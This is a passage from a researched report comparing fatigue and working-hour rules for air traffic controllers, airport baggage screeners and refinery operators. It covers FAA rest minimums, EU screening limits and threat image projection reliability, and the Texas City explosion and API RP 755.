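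The panel recommended abolishing the rattler and requiring "sufficient time off-duty (e.g., 10-12 hours)" before every shift, possibly with more before midnight shifts. It argued that eight or nine hours were clearly too few and that the same break allows less sleep at some times of day than at others, but it didn't present a calculation showing that ten hours was the correct minimum.

### Ten hours, or twelve around a midnight shift

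The FAA's administrator, Michael Whitaker, acted at once, ordering at least 10 hours off before any shift and 12 before a midnight shift, to take effect within 90 days (Whitaker, 2024, *Updated Fatigue Rules*). He defined a midnight shift as one with most of its hours between 10.30 p.m. and 6.30 a.m.

NATCA, the controllers' union, had complained about fatigue for years but opposed introducing longer breaks immediately. AVweb's *FAA Announces Revised Air Traffic Controller Rest Guidelines* reported that the union feared the change would leave shifts short of staff and increase overtime, which could cancel out the benefit of the extra rest.

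The objection is reasonable, although longer breaks don't directly increase the number of controllers a facility needs, since someone on the new schedule can still work five 8-hour shifts a week. But the shifts are harder to arrange. Under the old rules, a manager could fill a gap on Thursday night with someone who had finished work at 3 p.m., but the new rules require someone who finished by 11 a.m. or had the day off. At a facility with few staff, that person may be on a sixth working day.

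In July the FAA (2024) announced an agreement with NATCA that kept Whitaker's minimums and added 12 hours off after a midnight shift. The FAA also promised to limit consecutive overtime assignments and make better use of rest breaks. The new minimums took effect in January 2025, about eight months after Whitaker's order, because the two sides had agreed to introduce them with the 2025 schedules.

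The rest rule makes the usual rattler illegal, but managers could keep its pattern by moving the shifts. If Wednesday's shift started at 7.30 a.m. and Thursday's ran from 3 a.m. to 11 a.m., the controller would have at least ten hours off before each and 12 before the 11 p.m. shift on Thursday night. Thursday's early shift wouldn't count as a midnight shift, because only three and a half of its eight hours fall before 6.30 a.m. The controller would then work the end of one night and all of the next.

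There is no evidence that any facility has tried this. But the panel had heard that facilities often started the Thursday day shift at 5 or 6 a.m. to fit in the eight or nine hours off needed before the midnight shift. A minimum break doesn't stop a roster like the rattler from starting each shift earlier than the last, so the FAA and NATCA also set up a group to work out how to eliminate the rattler in 2026.

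The new minimums are also easier to change than the airline pilots' limits, which are federal regulations. Whitaker put the controllers' minimums in an internal FAA order and asked his staff to explore whether similar regulations were feasible for controllers. The existing regulation for controllers is much looser. It restricts them to ten hours of duty in any 24 unless they have had at least eight hours' rest.

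### Why longer breaks don't end six-day weeks

Suppose a facility has 500 shifts to fill each week, enough for 100 controllers working five shifts each. With only 90 controllers, each must average 5.6 shifts, and with 83, six. Six 8-hour shifts that start at the same time each day leave 16 hours between shifts and 40 hours at the end of the week. This schedule satisfies both the 10-hour minimum and the FAA's requirement for 30 hours off in any seven days, so a controller can work six days a week indefinitely without breaking either rule.

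The National Academies reported that between the financial years 2010 and 2024 the controller workforce shrank by 13 per cent while traffic grew by 4 per cent. Annual overtime per controller rose by 126 hours, or 308 per cent, which implies an increase from about 41 hours to 167, the equivalent of about 21 full shifts. Regular hours fell by 79, so each controller's total annual hours rose by only about 47.

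The extra work is unevenly spread. In the first three quarters of 2024, about 6 per cent of two-week time sheets recorded at least 96 hours, the equivalent of two 6-day weeks. At nine of the 313 facilities, including the large New York control centre, the share was above 20 per cent. A national average would obscure these controllers' long hours, just as the nuclear industry's averages obscured those of its most overworked staff.

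Staff shortages explain only part of the rise in overtime. The correlation between staffing and overtime was weak, at roughly −0.4, although the committee had expected overtime to be concentrated at understaffed facilities. In a simple linear model, differences in staffing account for only about 15 per cent of the variation in overtime. Facilities with at least 15 per cent more staff than the FAA's standard still used overtime for 6 or 7 per cent of their hours, compared with 9 to 12 per cent at the most understaffed ones. FAA officials regard anything above 2 per cent as a possible sign of a shortage.

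The pattern is similar when 2019 is compared with 2024. Overtime per controller rose by 138 per cent at 82 facilities where traffic rose and staffing fell, but it still rose by 82 per cent at 71 facilities where traffic fell and staffing improved. Staffing is measured against the FAA's own standard, which may be wrong for some facilities, but such errors are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

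Poor scheduling probably explains some of the overtime. At the tower in Columbus, Ohio, traffic fell by 8 per cent and the number of fully qualified controllers rose by 3 per cent, yet overtime grew by 23 per cent. The tower scheduled 27 controllers on Mondays, although the FAA's software recommended 18. Some controllers complained about compulsory 6-day weeks with "nothing to do" on the overtime days. Hiring more people wouldn't necessarily have solved this. Managers there negotiate how many people work each shift with local union officials, and the FAA doesn't appear to require them to aim for the most efficient number.

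Scheduling tools also affect whether facilities follow the rest rules. Fixed limits are easy to check, but someone has to check schedules against them before shifts begin. The FAA checked its published schedules for 2024 and found more than 4,000 breaches of its fatigue rules, including short breaks and runs of more than six working days. Most facilities use scheduling software that prevents only a narrow set of these breaches. The FAA bought a more capable system in 2010, but in 2017 it abandoned plans to use it nationwide after union representatives complained about bugs and conflicts with their contract.

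The FAA has also had a fatigue risk management system for controllers since 2011. By 2024 the system had the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff to run about 30 activities, and the panel found little sign that anyone had evaluated the results. The committee asked how an effective system could have allowed the rattler to continue. Unlike an airline, the FAA could keep using its preferred rosters without showing an outside regulator that its system worked.

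Nobody has established how much any of this affects accidents. The FAA collects incident data and controllers' fatigue reports, but hasn't released enough for independent research. The committee couldn't separate the effects of short staffing from those of bad rosters, and recommended that the FAA release the data with names removed. It also asked the agency to work out how many more controllers the longer breaks would require.

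### Europe's rostering law

Regulation (EU) 2017/373, whose rules on controllers' fatigue have applied since January 2020, requires each air traffic service provider to run a rostering system that sets:

- the maximum number of consecutive working days;
- the maximum length of a duty;
- the longest time a controller can work without a break;
- the ratio of duty time to breaks;
- the minimum rest between duties;
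- the maximum number of consecutive duties that run into the night;
- the minimum rest after such a duty;
- the minimum number of rest periods in each roster cycle.

Providers must consult their controllers, or the controllers' representatives, when they develop and apply the system. The providers choose all the values. EASA (2024) explained that the drafters set none because there was no consensus on what they should be.

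To an individual controller, a provider's roster rules can look just like a fixed limit. If the provider sets a maximum duty of nine hours, a ten-hour duty breaks its rules. But another provider could set the maximum at ten hours and comply with the same regulation. General EU working-time law still applies, including a normal minimum of 11 hours' rest a day, though it allows exceptions for services that run around the clock.

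This approach suits a service whose workplaces differ widely. A small airport that closes at night doesn't need the same roster as a control centre that handles traffic from several countries at 3 a.m. The list also requires providers to address night work and time at the position, which a single minimum break wouldn't cover. The risk is that an understaffed provider will choose numbers to fit the staff it has, and a national regulator will have no common value to compare them with.

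In late 2022, EASA commissioned a study of how the system was working. A consortium led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre and Welbees examined how providers had applied the rules, how tired controllers were and why, and how providers could manage fatigue in future. According to EASA's *Air traffic controller (ATCO) fatigue*, 36 providers and 236 controllers took part. EASA's *Analysis, Prevention and Management of Air Traffic Controller Fatigue* (2024) reports that the researchers analysed 1,414 duties, about six per controller, and 2,416 work sessions.

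That sample is enough to identify broad causes of fatigue, but not to rank providers' rosters. If the controllers were spread evenly across the 36 providers, each provider would have only six or seven people in the sample, so one unusually poor sleeper could noticeably change its result.

In *Assessing Fatigue Risk and Mitigation Strategies for Air Traffic Controllers*, Vrancken, Cabon and colleagues (2025) found critical levels of fatigue on 5.6 per cent of the duties they analysed. They list the top five contributing factors as night shifts, difficult weather, monotonous traffic, accumulated sleep debt and long periods of work without a break. Limits on hours can address night shifts, sleep debt and long periods without a break, but can do little about the weather. Monotony calls for a change of task or more frequent breaks.

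Fatigue at night could also be much higher than the overall figure. If a fifth of the duties were night shifts and all the critical fatigue occurred on them, the rate on those shifts would be 28 per cent. A provider would need to know its own rate for each type of shift before deciding which limits to tighten.

Vrancken and colleagues recommend better rostering, closer monitoring of fatigue and practical measures within each organisation. These can all work without a common European maximum, but they rely on providers to look for fatigue and act on it. Like any other operator that studies its own hazards, a provider has a reason to look less hard if finding fatigue means it has to hire more controllers.

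### Britain's fixed scheme

Britain had set common limits on controllers' hours long before the European regulation. Its Scheme for the Regulation of Air Traffic Controllers' Hours limited a duty to ten hours and normally required 12 hours between duties, whether or not the next one was at night. Controllers could direct traffic for no more than two hours before taking a break of at least 30 minutes.

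The American rattler would have violated the British rest rule at the same two breaks where it violates the new American one. Only the shortfall before Wednesday's shift would have been larger, at two and a half hours instead of half an hour. The rearranged roster, with a Thursday shift from 3 a.m. to 11 a.m., would also have violated the British rule, because it leaves only ten hours before Wednesday's shift and 11.5 before Thursday's. Britain also had separate limits on night duties, including a maximum of two in a row and a long break afterwards.

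## Airport baggage screeners: a time limit and a running test of performance

European airport screeners normally have to stop looking at X-ray images of bags after 20 minutes. Many airports also test them throughout the day by inserting images of fake threats into the X-rays of real bags. The tests give regulators a regular measure of how well each screener detects threats. Regulators have no such measure of how well reactor operators and pilots detect problems.

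### Twenty minutes on, ten minutes off

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets the time limit. People who screen cabin bags "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images", and must then take a break from reviewing images for at least 10 minutes. The same limit applies to screening hold baggage and cargo. It applies only while images arrive in an uninterrupted flow.

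Screeners don't have to rest during the 10 minutes. They usually move to another position at the checkpoint, where they search bags by hand or help passengers unload their belongings. The rule also doesn't limit total viewing time per day, so a screener on the shortest permitted cycle could look at images for 40 minutes of every hour, or 5 hours and 20 minutes in an 8-hour shift. The rule therefore addresses the vigilance decrement but not long shifts or too little sleep.

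The regulation's preamble doesn't explain the 20-minute figure. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues write in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023) that it didn't come from research on X-ray images. An airport security expert told them it probably came from laboratory work on vigilance, where performance often drops after about 15 minutes.

A bag stays on the screen until the screener decides about it or runs out of time, whereas the signals in those experiments were brief. The image is also much more cluttered than Mackworth's blank dial, and the screener has to search it for many kinds of object. These differences made it uncertain whether the laboratory results would apply to screeners.

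### False threats in real bags

The test is called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button or marks the spot. If the software added the threat, the system reports a successful detection, and the screener checks the bag again without the added image. The system also displays a message if the screener misses an added threat.

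The system records the time, whether the screener detected the threat, and how long the image was on display (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*). The main score is the hit rate, the share of false threats that the screener detects.

EU rules require extra training for any screener whose hit rate falls below a threshold. At many airports, these screeners can't return to screening until they pass a test in reading X-ray images, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Some airports also reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

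A score with such consequences should reflect ability more than luck, since some screeners happen to get easier images than others. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined this in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, using about 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

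reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors).

About 100 false threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first indication. Decisions with consequences for an individual call for at least 0.8. If a test with reliability r₁ becomes k times as long, its new reliability is

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁).

The researchers found that this formula fitted the airport's data well. The table applies it to the 0.7 figure for 100 threats, assuming the airport's rate of 2.9 false threats per 100 bags.

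| False threats in the score | Bags screened | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 690 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 1,720 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 3,450 | 0.70 |
| 345 | 11,900 | 0.89 |

The average screener there saw 345 false threats in six months, enough to judge their performance reliably. But Latscha and colleagues report that airports usually score anyone who has seen at least 20, and at that number about two-thirds of the variation in scores is noise.

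Even a good six-month score can't show whether a screener is tired today. In the field trial described below, screeners saw about three false threats per ordinary 20-minute spell, or about 17 in a shift of six spells. A screener who normally detects 86 per cent would miss two or three of these, and about four if their hit rate dropped by ten points. But even when rested, they would miss four or more by chance on about one shift in five.

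### Up to an hour at the screen

Researchers can measure the effect of longer spells by combining results from many screeners. Buser and colleagues did this at an international airport over 18 weeks, excluding the first two from the analysis. They randomly assigned screeners to two groups and analysed those who completed at least eight sessions. The 22 screeners in one group could look at images for up to 60 minutes, or stop earlier if they felt tired or lost concentration. The 19 in the other group kept to about 20 minutes. Everyone worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint.

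| | Up to 60 minutes | About 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,170 | 1,206 |
| Average session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| False threats detected | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a manual search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Average time per image | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

None of the differences in the last three rows was statistically significant. The long-session group reported more engagement with the work and didn't report more distress. Its members said, on average, that continuing became difficult after 39 minutes and that the best session length was 32 minutes.

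Within the long sessions, the effect of time depended on how fast the bags came. At low and average rates, the researchers found no significant decline in detection. At high rates, their model implies a fall from about 87 per cent fairly early in a session to 81 per cent fairly late (one standard deviation below and above the average time). Only 15 per cent of the images came at rates classed as high. At all rates, screeners also became slightly faster and sent fewer bags for a search as a session went on.

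The researchers suggest repeating the trial in remote screening rooms at other airports, then at checkpoints, and allowing spells of 30 to 40 minutes if the results are similar. CASRA (2023), a Swiss research centre that Schwaninger chairs, described that length as feasible provided screeners can stop early. Screeners in the trial could leave if they felt tired, so the later minutes came disproportionately from people who felt able to continue, and a compulsory 40-minute spell might produce worse results.

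The trial was also small. The published averages and the spread between screeners give a rough 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference in detection, from about 4 percentage points worse with long sessions to 3.5 points better. A fall of 4 points would mean over a quarter more missed threats. The trial found no harm, but it would pass an equivalence test, like the one the FAA requested for pilots' rest breaks, only if the regulator accepted a margin of about 4 points.

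Larger datasets do show a decline. Latscha and colleagues analysed 642,035 decisions on false threats by 1,482 screeners and found that detection fell with time even within ordinary spells of about 20 minutes. If the images were spread evenly over the spell, their model implies a fall of about one percentage point from start to finish. The fall was steeper when bags came faster. It was just as steep in a quiet room as at a noisy checkpoint, although detection was about one percentage point higher in the quiet room throughout.

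Buser and colleagues describe an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez, which covered spells of up to 30 minutes. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, the share of threats they missed rose from 6 per cent to 8 per cent after 20 minutes and 13 per cent after 30. At a busy checkpoint, 20 minutes therefore seems a sensible limit, even if nobody chose it for that reason. A better fixed limit might allow longer spells when bags come slowly.

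Differences between screeners affect detection much more than time spent screening does. In Latscha and colleagues' model, a screener one standard deviation above the average detects about 92 per cent of false threats, and one a standard deviation below detects about 80 per cent. Better selection and training could therefore improve detection more than shorter spells would. But the field trial covered sessions between 4 a.m. and 8 p.m., and the larger study excluded those between 10 p.m. and 3 a.m., so neither provides much evidence about screeners in the middle of the night.

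### Missing what rarely appears

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) tested the effects of target frequency and breaks in a laboratory experiment with 71 professional screeners. Each screener took an hour-long test twice, once with a threat in half the bags and once with a threat in one bag in eight. Some had a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the others worked straight through.

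When threats were rarer, the screeners detected a smaller share of them but raised fewer false alarms. They had become less willing to report a threat, one of the three explanations of the vigilance decrement. Their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones didn't decline over the hour, with or without breaks, though screeners without breaks reported more distress.

Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, adds that the shift took time. Screeners knew in advance how common threats would be, but in the test with fewer threats, their false alarms fell only after the first 20 minutes. They seem to have adjusted more to what they saw than to what the researchers had told them.

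Willingness to report also affects what a hit rate means. The simplest measure of ability is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts each into a position on a bell curve. A screener with 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms has a d′ of about 2, and so does one with 93 per cent hits and 31 per cent false alarms. The second has the better score but no better eye, and sends almost twice as many harmless bags for a search. Buser's experiment suggests that d′ itself needs adjusting for X-ray images, but the same problem remains: an airport that rewards hits alone also rewards suspicion.

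Real bombs appear in far fewer than one bag in eight. False threats partly make up for this by keeping screeners used to finding things, but only if screeners can't easily tell them from real threats. A screener who recognises the false threats effectively has two jobs, finding common fakes and finding real weapons that almost never appear, and the score measures only the first.

### Can screeners spot the fakes?

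Screeners can sometimes tell that a threat image is false. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of 600 false-threat images from their airport. The screeners judged that 24 per cent had visible flaws, such as a bomb that appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26 per cent showed unrealistic situations, such as a gun lying alone on a tray. In total, 34 per cent had at least one of these problems.

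In the worst case, if screeners detected all of those images because they looked fake, an overall hit rate of 85.5 per cent would mean a rate of only 78 per cent on the convincing ones. This probably overstates the problem, since someone rating an image for flaws will notice more than someone with four seconds to clear a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the other two-thirds looked realistic and that the system still serves its purpose, but they want airports to reduce the flaws.

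Even a perfectly realistic image becomes easier to spot when a screener has seen the same gun before. The airport with 1.2 million results used two collections of about 1,000 images each, showing every item from four angles, and replaced at least 10 per cent of the images a year. Hit rates rose over the four years, which may be because screeners got better at finding weapons in general or because they learnt to recognise the images in the collection. As more screeners approached the maximum score, they became harder to tell apart, and the number of false threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 92 to 205.

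The best evidence against both objections comes from covert tests, in which people working for the airport try to carry real prohibited items through security. Buser and colleagues compared the results of nearly 1,200 such tests with the 474 screeners' scores on false threats. Screeners with higher scores were also more likely to catch the real items. The screeners caught about 80 per cent of the real items, a lower rate than for the false threats.

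The score is therefore useful for comparing screeners but overstates how many real weapons they would find. An earlier American-led study of the same question found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another, so the result needs repeating elsewhere. Covert tests can't replace the score for judging individual screeners, because the airport averaged only about two and a half tests per screener in four years.

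### Keeping both the limit and the score

No authority appears to have replaced the time limit with a performance standard. EU screeners are subject to both, and a good score doesn't entitle them to a longer spell. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended the security rules in February 2026 but did not change the 20-minute limit. Britain kept its own version of the rules when it left the EU. According to the Department for Transport's *The Aviation Security (Amendment, Revocation and Consequential Provision) Regulations 2026* (2026), the government proposed in January to revoke what remained of that version and move its content elsewhere, with only limited policy changes.

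The field trial came closest to replacing the time limit with a performance test. The national aviation authority let one group exceed 20 minutes on condition that the researchers regularly monitored detection and stopped at once if security was at risk. A permanent scheme could work similarly, with the regulator judging an airport's combined results instead of each person's shift. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a drop of one percentage point in detection, an airport would need about 19,000 false threats under the 20-minute limit and as many again under longer sessions, or more if results from the same screener tend to be alike. The trial recorded fewer than 10,000 in total, but the airport with 1.2 million results collected about 25,000 a month.

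A small airport might need years to collect that many, so a fixed limit would still be more practical there. Larger airports would also need to update their images regularly and count false alarms. Otherwise, the combined score could stay high while screeners got worse at finding real weapons.

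## Refineries and British major-hazard sites: standards that operators write or fill in

American refineries have no federal limit on their operators' hours. Instead, they have a voluntary standard that the industry's trade association published in 2010, after an explosion in Texas. British law lets the company that runs a major-hazard site set most of the numbers, but the company must be able to show an inspector that it has the risk under control.

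### Twenty-nine days without a day off

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance when they overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents but can't make or enforce rules, spent two years on the case.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructed the crew's schedules and found that the operator at the control panel had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 consecutive days. Three of his colleagues had worked 31, 33 and 37 days in a row.

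Work and commuting left the panel operator about 11 hours a day. Meals, chores, errands and his family took up much of that, and he slept for five or six hours, about an hour and a half less than usual. Over 29 days, this added up to 43.5 hours of lost sleep. His run of short nights was twice as long as the one in the two-week laboratory experiment. He rarely took breaks, and he ate his meals at the panel.

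He was working 84 hours a week, with 12 hours between shifts. A compulsory day off or a weekly limit, such as the 72-hour maximum for American reactor operators, would have made a difference, but a 10-hour minimum break would not have.

The investigators used a method from NASA and the National Transportation Safety Board to check first whether the usual causes of fatigue were present, and then whether the crew's performance showed its effects. The causes were plainly present. For three hours, nobody noticed that liquid was flowing into the tower but not out. The crew also relieved repeated pressure spikes without working out what was causing them. Tired people often focus on one symptom in this way, and the investigators concluded that fatigue had probably contributed.

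It is hard to say how much fatigue contributed, because other problems could have misled a well-rested person too. The level gauge showed about 8 feet of liquid when there were 158, and a separate high-level alarm failed. The control system showed the incoming and outgoing flows on different screens, and the operator's training hadn't covered overfilled towers.

He was also doing too much. BP had estimated that routine work on his three units took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, not counting startups. In 1999, when BP cut fixed costs by nearly a quarter, it had merged two panel jobs into one. An internal review in 2001 had called for a second panel operator during startups, but managers didn't provide one that day. Two operators would have had a better chance of noticing that the readings didn't fit together, as would one who was rested.

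BP had no policy on fatigue, and its union contract set minimum weekly hours but no maximum. Neither the Occupational Safety and Health Administration nor the industry had a fatigue rule or guideline for refineries. The Board therefore recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), which is the industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union jointly develop a national standard that would at least "limit hours and days of work".

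### The industry's standard

API formed a committee in 2008 under the procedures of the American National Standards Institute, which checks how organisations write standards but not the standards' content. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Draft Recommendations Evaluation for Public Comment* (2013), the committee typically had 15 to 20 representatives of refining, chemical and construction companies or their associations, one to three from the union, and fewer than five others. The union withdrew in August 2009 in protest at the imbalance, and API finished the work without it.

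In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published the finished standard, *Fatigue Risk Management Systems for Personnel in the Refining and Petrochemical Industries*, which is also known as Recommended Practice (RP) 755. It was meant for staff who commute daily. It recommended that companies run a fatigue risk management system like those some airlines use, with limits on hours as one part.

The first edition allowed seven consecutive 12-hour shifts during normal operation and 14 during an outage, planned or not. People on 8-hour shifts could work 19 in a row during an outage. Staff then had to get at least 36 hours off, or 48 if they asked. In slides for a federal panel on fatigue, Lerman gives a maximum of 16 or 18 hours for a single extended shift, allowed only to cover an unplanned gap or a safety-critical task.

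A company could exceed the limits through an exception process. The worker's immediate supervisor and another manager had to assess the risk in writing and plan how to reduce it. This process resembles a waiver at a nuclear plant, except that no federal inspector enforces the grounds for an exception.

The outage limits matter most because the Texas City crew had been working an outage schedule. For someone on fixed 12-hour shifts, a 36-hour break means missing one shift. Fourteen shifts and one day off make a 15-day cycle with 168 hours of work, or about 78 hours a week, compared with 84 at Texas City. The table applies that cycle to the four operators.

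| Operator at Texas City | Days worked in a row | Days the 2010 outage limits would have allowed in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| Control panel, day shift | 29 | 28 |
| Outside operator, day shift | 31 | 29 |
| Lead operator, night shift | 33 | 31 |
| Lead operator, day shift | 37 | 35 |

So the limits written in response to the explosion would have given the panel operator one day off. The standard also required companies to design their fatigue systems so that people didn't frequently work near the limits over the long term, and advised them to give "due consideration" to whether staff were rested during outages. Neither provision set a lower numerical limit for schedulers to follow.

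### "Shall" and "should"

API's standards use "shall" for what a company must do to conform and "should" for advice. The standard was voluntary, so even a "shall" bound only companies that adopted it.

Most of the hour limits used "shall", but a company only "should" have a written fatigue policy, name a manager responsible for it, assess whether staffing was adequate, consider fatigue when investigating accidents and periodically review the system. In 2013 the Board's staff objected that the "should" items were the essential parts, and proposed classifying API's response to the recommendation as unacceptable.

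Their best argument was that a company could conform to the standard and use its generous hour limits without the protection that was supposed to make them safe. API had justified those limits on the grounds that a fatigue management system would provide extra protection, but a company could treat most of that system as optional and still conform.

The staff also drew on API's own technical guide, in which API acknowledged that research had linked working more than 60 hours a week, or more than five consecutive 12-hour days, to ill effects including reduced safety. API also acknowledged that no peer-reviewed study had examined 14 consecutive 10-hour or 12-hour shifts among people who commute daily, and that 19 consecutive 8-hour shifts far exceeded scientific recommendations. The staff cited an estimate that 60 to 75 per cent of major accidents in continuous processes happen outside routine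 running, which is a reason not to relax the limits during outages.

The staff also thought the standard relied too much on workers and supervisors to notice fatigue, since people judge their own tiredness poorly. The American College of Occupational and Environmental Medicine (2013), which represents workplace doctors, disagreed. It considered training and self-assessment as important as any other part of a fatigue system, because employers can't control what people do at home.

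API replied in the same consultation that the staff had misunderstood the limits. It described them as outer boundaries that would stop managers from abusing their discretion while still letting companies manage fatigue in other ways. API argued that strict limits encourage managers to check only for compliance, not whether anyone is tired, and push companies to schedule up to the maximum.

It also counted the standard's "shall" and "should" statements and found that 38 per cent were "shall", almost the same share as in two other API standards that the Board had received more favourably. This doesn't answer the objection, because a standard could contain hundreds of minor requirements and still leave the important one optional.

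API had better evidence that training can help. After a course for shift workers at a mining company, average sleep on the days between night shifts rose from 4.8 hours to 5.8. At a Swedish telephone company, accidents fell by 40 per cent among trained drivers and by 56 per cent among those in group discussions. These results support training, but they don't show that a trained refinery operator can safely work 14 days in a row.

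API looked to North Sea oil platforms, where people work 12-hour shifts for two or three weeks. When European regulators suggested flying crews home every seven days, an analysis found that the helicopter trip carried 83 times the fatality risk of working on the rig. Night workers offshore also slept more than people working shorter runs of nights onshore.

Platform workers live where they work, while the standard covers people who go home every day. API answered that refinery staff put their other commitments aside during an outage and so come to resemble workers at a remote site. The panel operator at Texas City is a counterexample, because he was on this kind of schedule and still had a commute, errands and children. He was only one person, but API supported its claim with operating experience, not sleep measurements.

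API also argued that a longer break can make night workers more tired. With one night off they tend to catch up on sleep, but with several they go back to sleeping at night and then have to readjust. Mark Callahan had made a similar objection to compulsory days off at nuclear plants. The argument doesn't apply to day workers, who could take two days off without disturbing their body clocks.

The union wanted companies to reduce "open shifts", vacancies known at least a week ahead that someone would have to fill on overtime, and to set industry-wide benchmarks for them. The number of open shifts would have been easy to collect, and outsiders could have used a rising count to see that a refinery was short of staff before anyone became exhausted. The committee recommended these steps but did not require them.

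### The second edition

The American Petroleum Institute's *Fatigue Risk Management Systems for Personnel in the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2019) replaced the first edition in May 2019. This time the union took part in the committee's meetings. The main changes listed in Inspectioneering's *API Releases New Edition of RP 755 to Address Worker Fatigue* (2019) include clearer hour limits and instructions for call-outs, when a company calls in someone who wasn't scheduled to work.

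The committee changed several "should" statements to "shall" and made approval stricter for the exceptions likely to cause the most fatigue. Under the American Petroleum Institute's *API RP 755* (2019), a site that decides to use the standard "shall" establish policies to meet its purpose, whereas the 2010 wording was "should". This partly closes the gap the Board's staff had found, though a site can still decide not to use the standard.

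Accounts of the new hour limits differ in emphasis. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the revision was meant to tighten limits on consecutive work hours and days, including during shutdowns. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021) describes the limits as simpler, with "increased flexibility and clarity".

In January 2021, the Board voted to close its recommendation as "Acceptable Action", almost 14 years after issuing it. Its summary of reasons covers the committee's make-up and the new edition's contents, but includes no data on operators' hours, sleep or errors. The vote therefore shows that the industry had written an acceptable standard, but not that refineries were following it.

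Nobody appears to have published figures on how many refineries follow the standard or how often they grant exceptions. According to the first edition's foreword, scientists and others were expected to evaluate the standard's effects over five years.

*Questions for Facilitated Discussions*, prepared by AFPM, a refiners' trade association, asks companies what they will do if a union contract prevents them from restricting overtime and they can't negotiate a change. It also asks whether they offer overtime by seniority, which could give the most hours to people who have already worked many. In a national agreement, the union and the industry had promised to meet within 60 days to discuss implementing the standard.

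Staffing is probably the larger obstacle. A union member at a refinery in Lemont, Illinois, told the Board in 2013 that his employer had cited an industry benchmark, compiled by the consultancy Solomon, when it cut jobs over the union's objections. Texas City's previous owner, Amoco, used the same benchmark in 1994 to calculate that cutting staff at two refineries by 18 per cent, to match the leanest quarter of the industry, would save $22 million to $33 million. A refinery that hires another crew to give people more days off looks worse in such a comparison, and a voluntary standard does not require its competitors to hire too.

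### British sites must make their own case

Britain's main safety law, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, sets a goal. Employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Operators of the most hazardous chemical sites must also give the regulator a report showing that they have taken the measures necessary to prevent major accidents. The Office for Nuclear Regulation judges nuclear sites in much the same way, and British reactor operators have no equivalent of the American 72-hour limit.

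General working-time law sets a low minimum level of protection. The Working Time Regulations 1998 limit the working week to an average of 48 hours, normally measured over 17 weeks, and workers can agree in writing to exceed it. Even without such an agreement, someone could work four 84-hour weeks, as the Texas City operator did, and stay within the limit if the other 13 weeks averaged about 37 hours. The regulations also provide for a weekly day off, but work in continuous industrial processes can be exempt if staff get equivalent rest later.

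Safety law and guidance are left to cover the gap between the legal minimum and safe practice. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most British workplaces, welcomed API's standard but told companies that following it would not be enough. They would still have to comply with British law and follow the good practice in HSE's own guidance, *Managing Shift Work*. Sites with major hazards would also have to consider how fatigue could lead to a major accident.

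HSE treats API's limits as triggers for further risk assessment, "not as working time limits". A Texas refinery that adopts the standard and schedules 14 shifts in an outage has conformed to the limit, but a British refinery with the same schedule must explain why it is safe. HSE adds that consistently working to the limits would be unacceptable in Britain. API agreed and said the same was true in the United States.

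Under this approach, an inspector at Texas City would have asked BP why the work needed 29 consecutive days, how much sleep it expected people to get, and how it had assessed the risk of a startup at the end of the run. The inspector could also have asked why one person was covering three units when BP's own review had called for two people. That last question may have mattered most, and an inspector enforcing only an hour limit would have had no reason to ask it.

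A company could support its answer with HSE's Fatigue and Risk Index, which uses a roster to estimate how sleepy people will be and how their accident risk compares with that on a standard schedule. According to API's reply, French regional airlines used a model, the Fatigue Risk Index, together with training, to win approval for shorter rest periods. Like the airlines' models, HSE's index is better for comparing rosters than for proving that one is safe, and it does not account for problems such as a broken level gauge.

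If the answers are poor, an inspector can serve an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for fixing the problem, or a prohibition notice, which stops the work when there is a risk of serious injury. HSE can also prosecute. In court, the employer has to prove that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more, whereas under the 1982 guidelines American nuclear inspectors had to make the case themselves.

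This makes a vague duty easier to enforce, but the regulator needs inspectors who know enough to challenge a roster, as with an airline's fatigue system. Published good practice helps because an inspector can start by asking why a company has departed from it.

HSE and API, however, disagree about how quickly shifts should rotate. HSE favours rapid rotation, in which people work only a few nights before changing shifts, so they build up less sleep debt but never adjust to nights. API replied that more recent research supports slower rotation, which gives the body clock time to adapt. A British site could try to defend either roster, and its inspector would have to decide whether the evidence applied to its workers.

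## Hospital doctors: trials that compared strict and flexible hours

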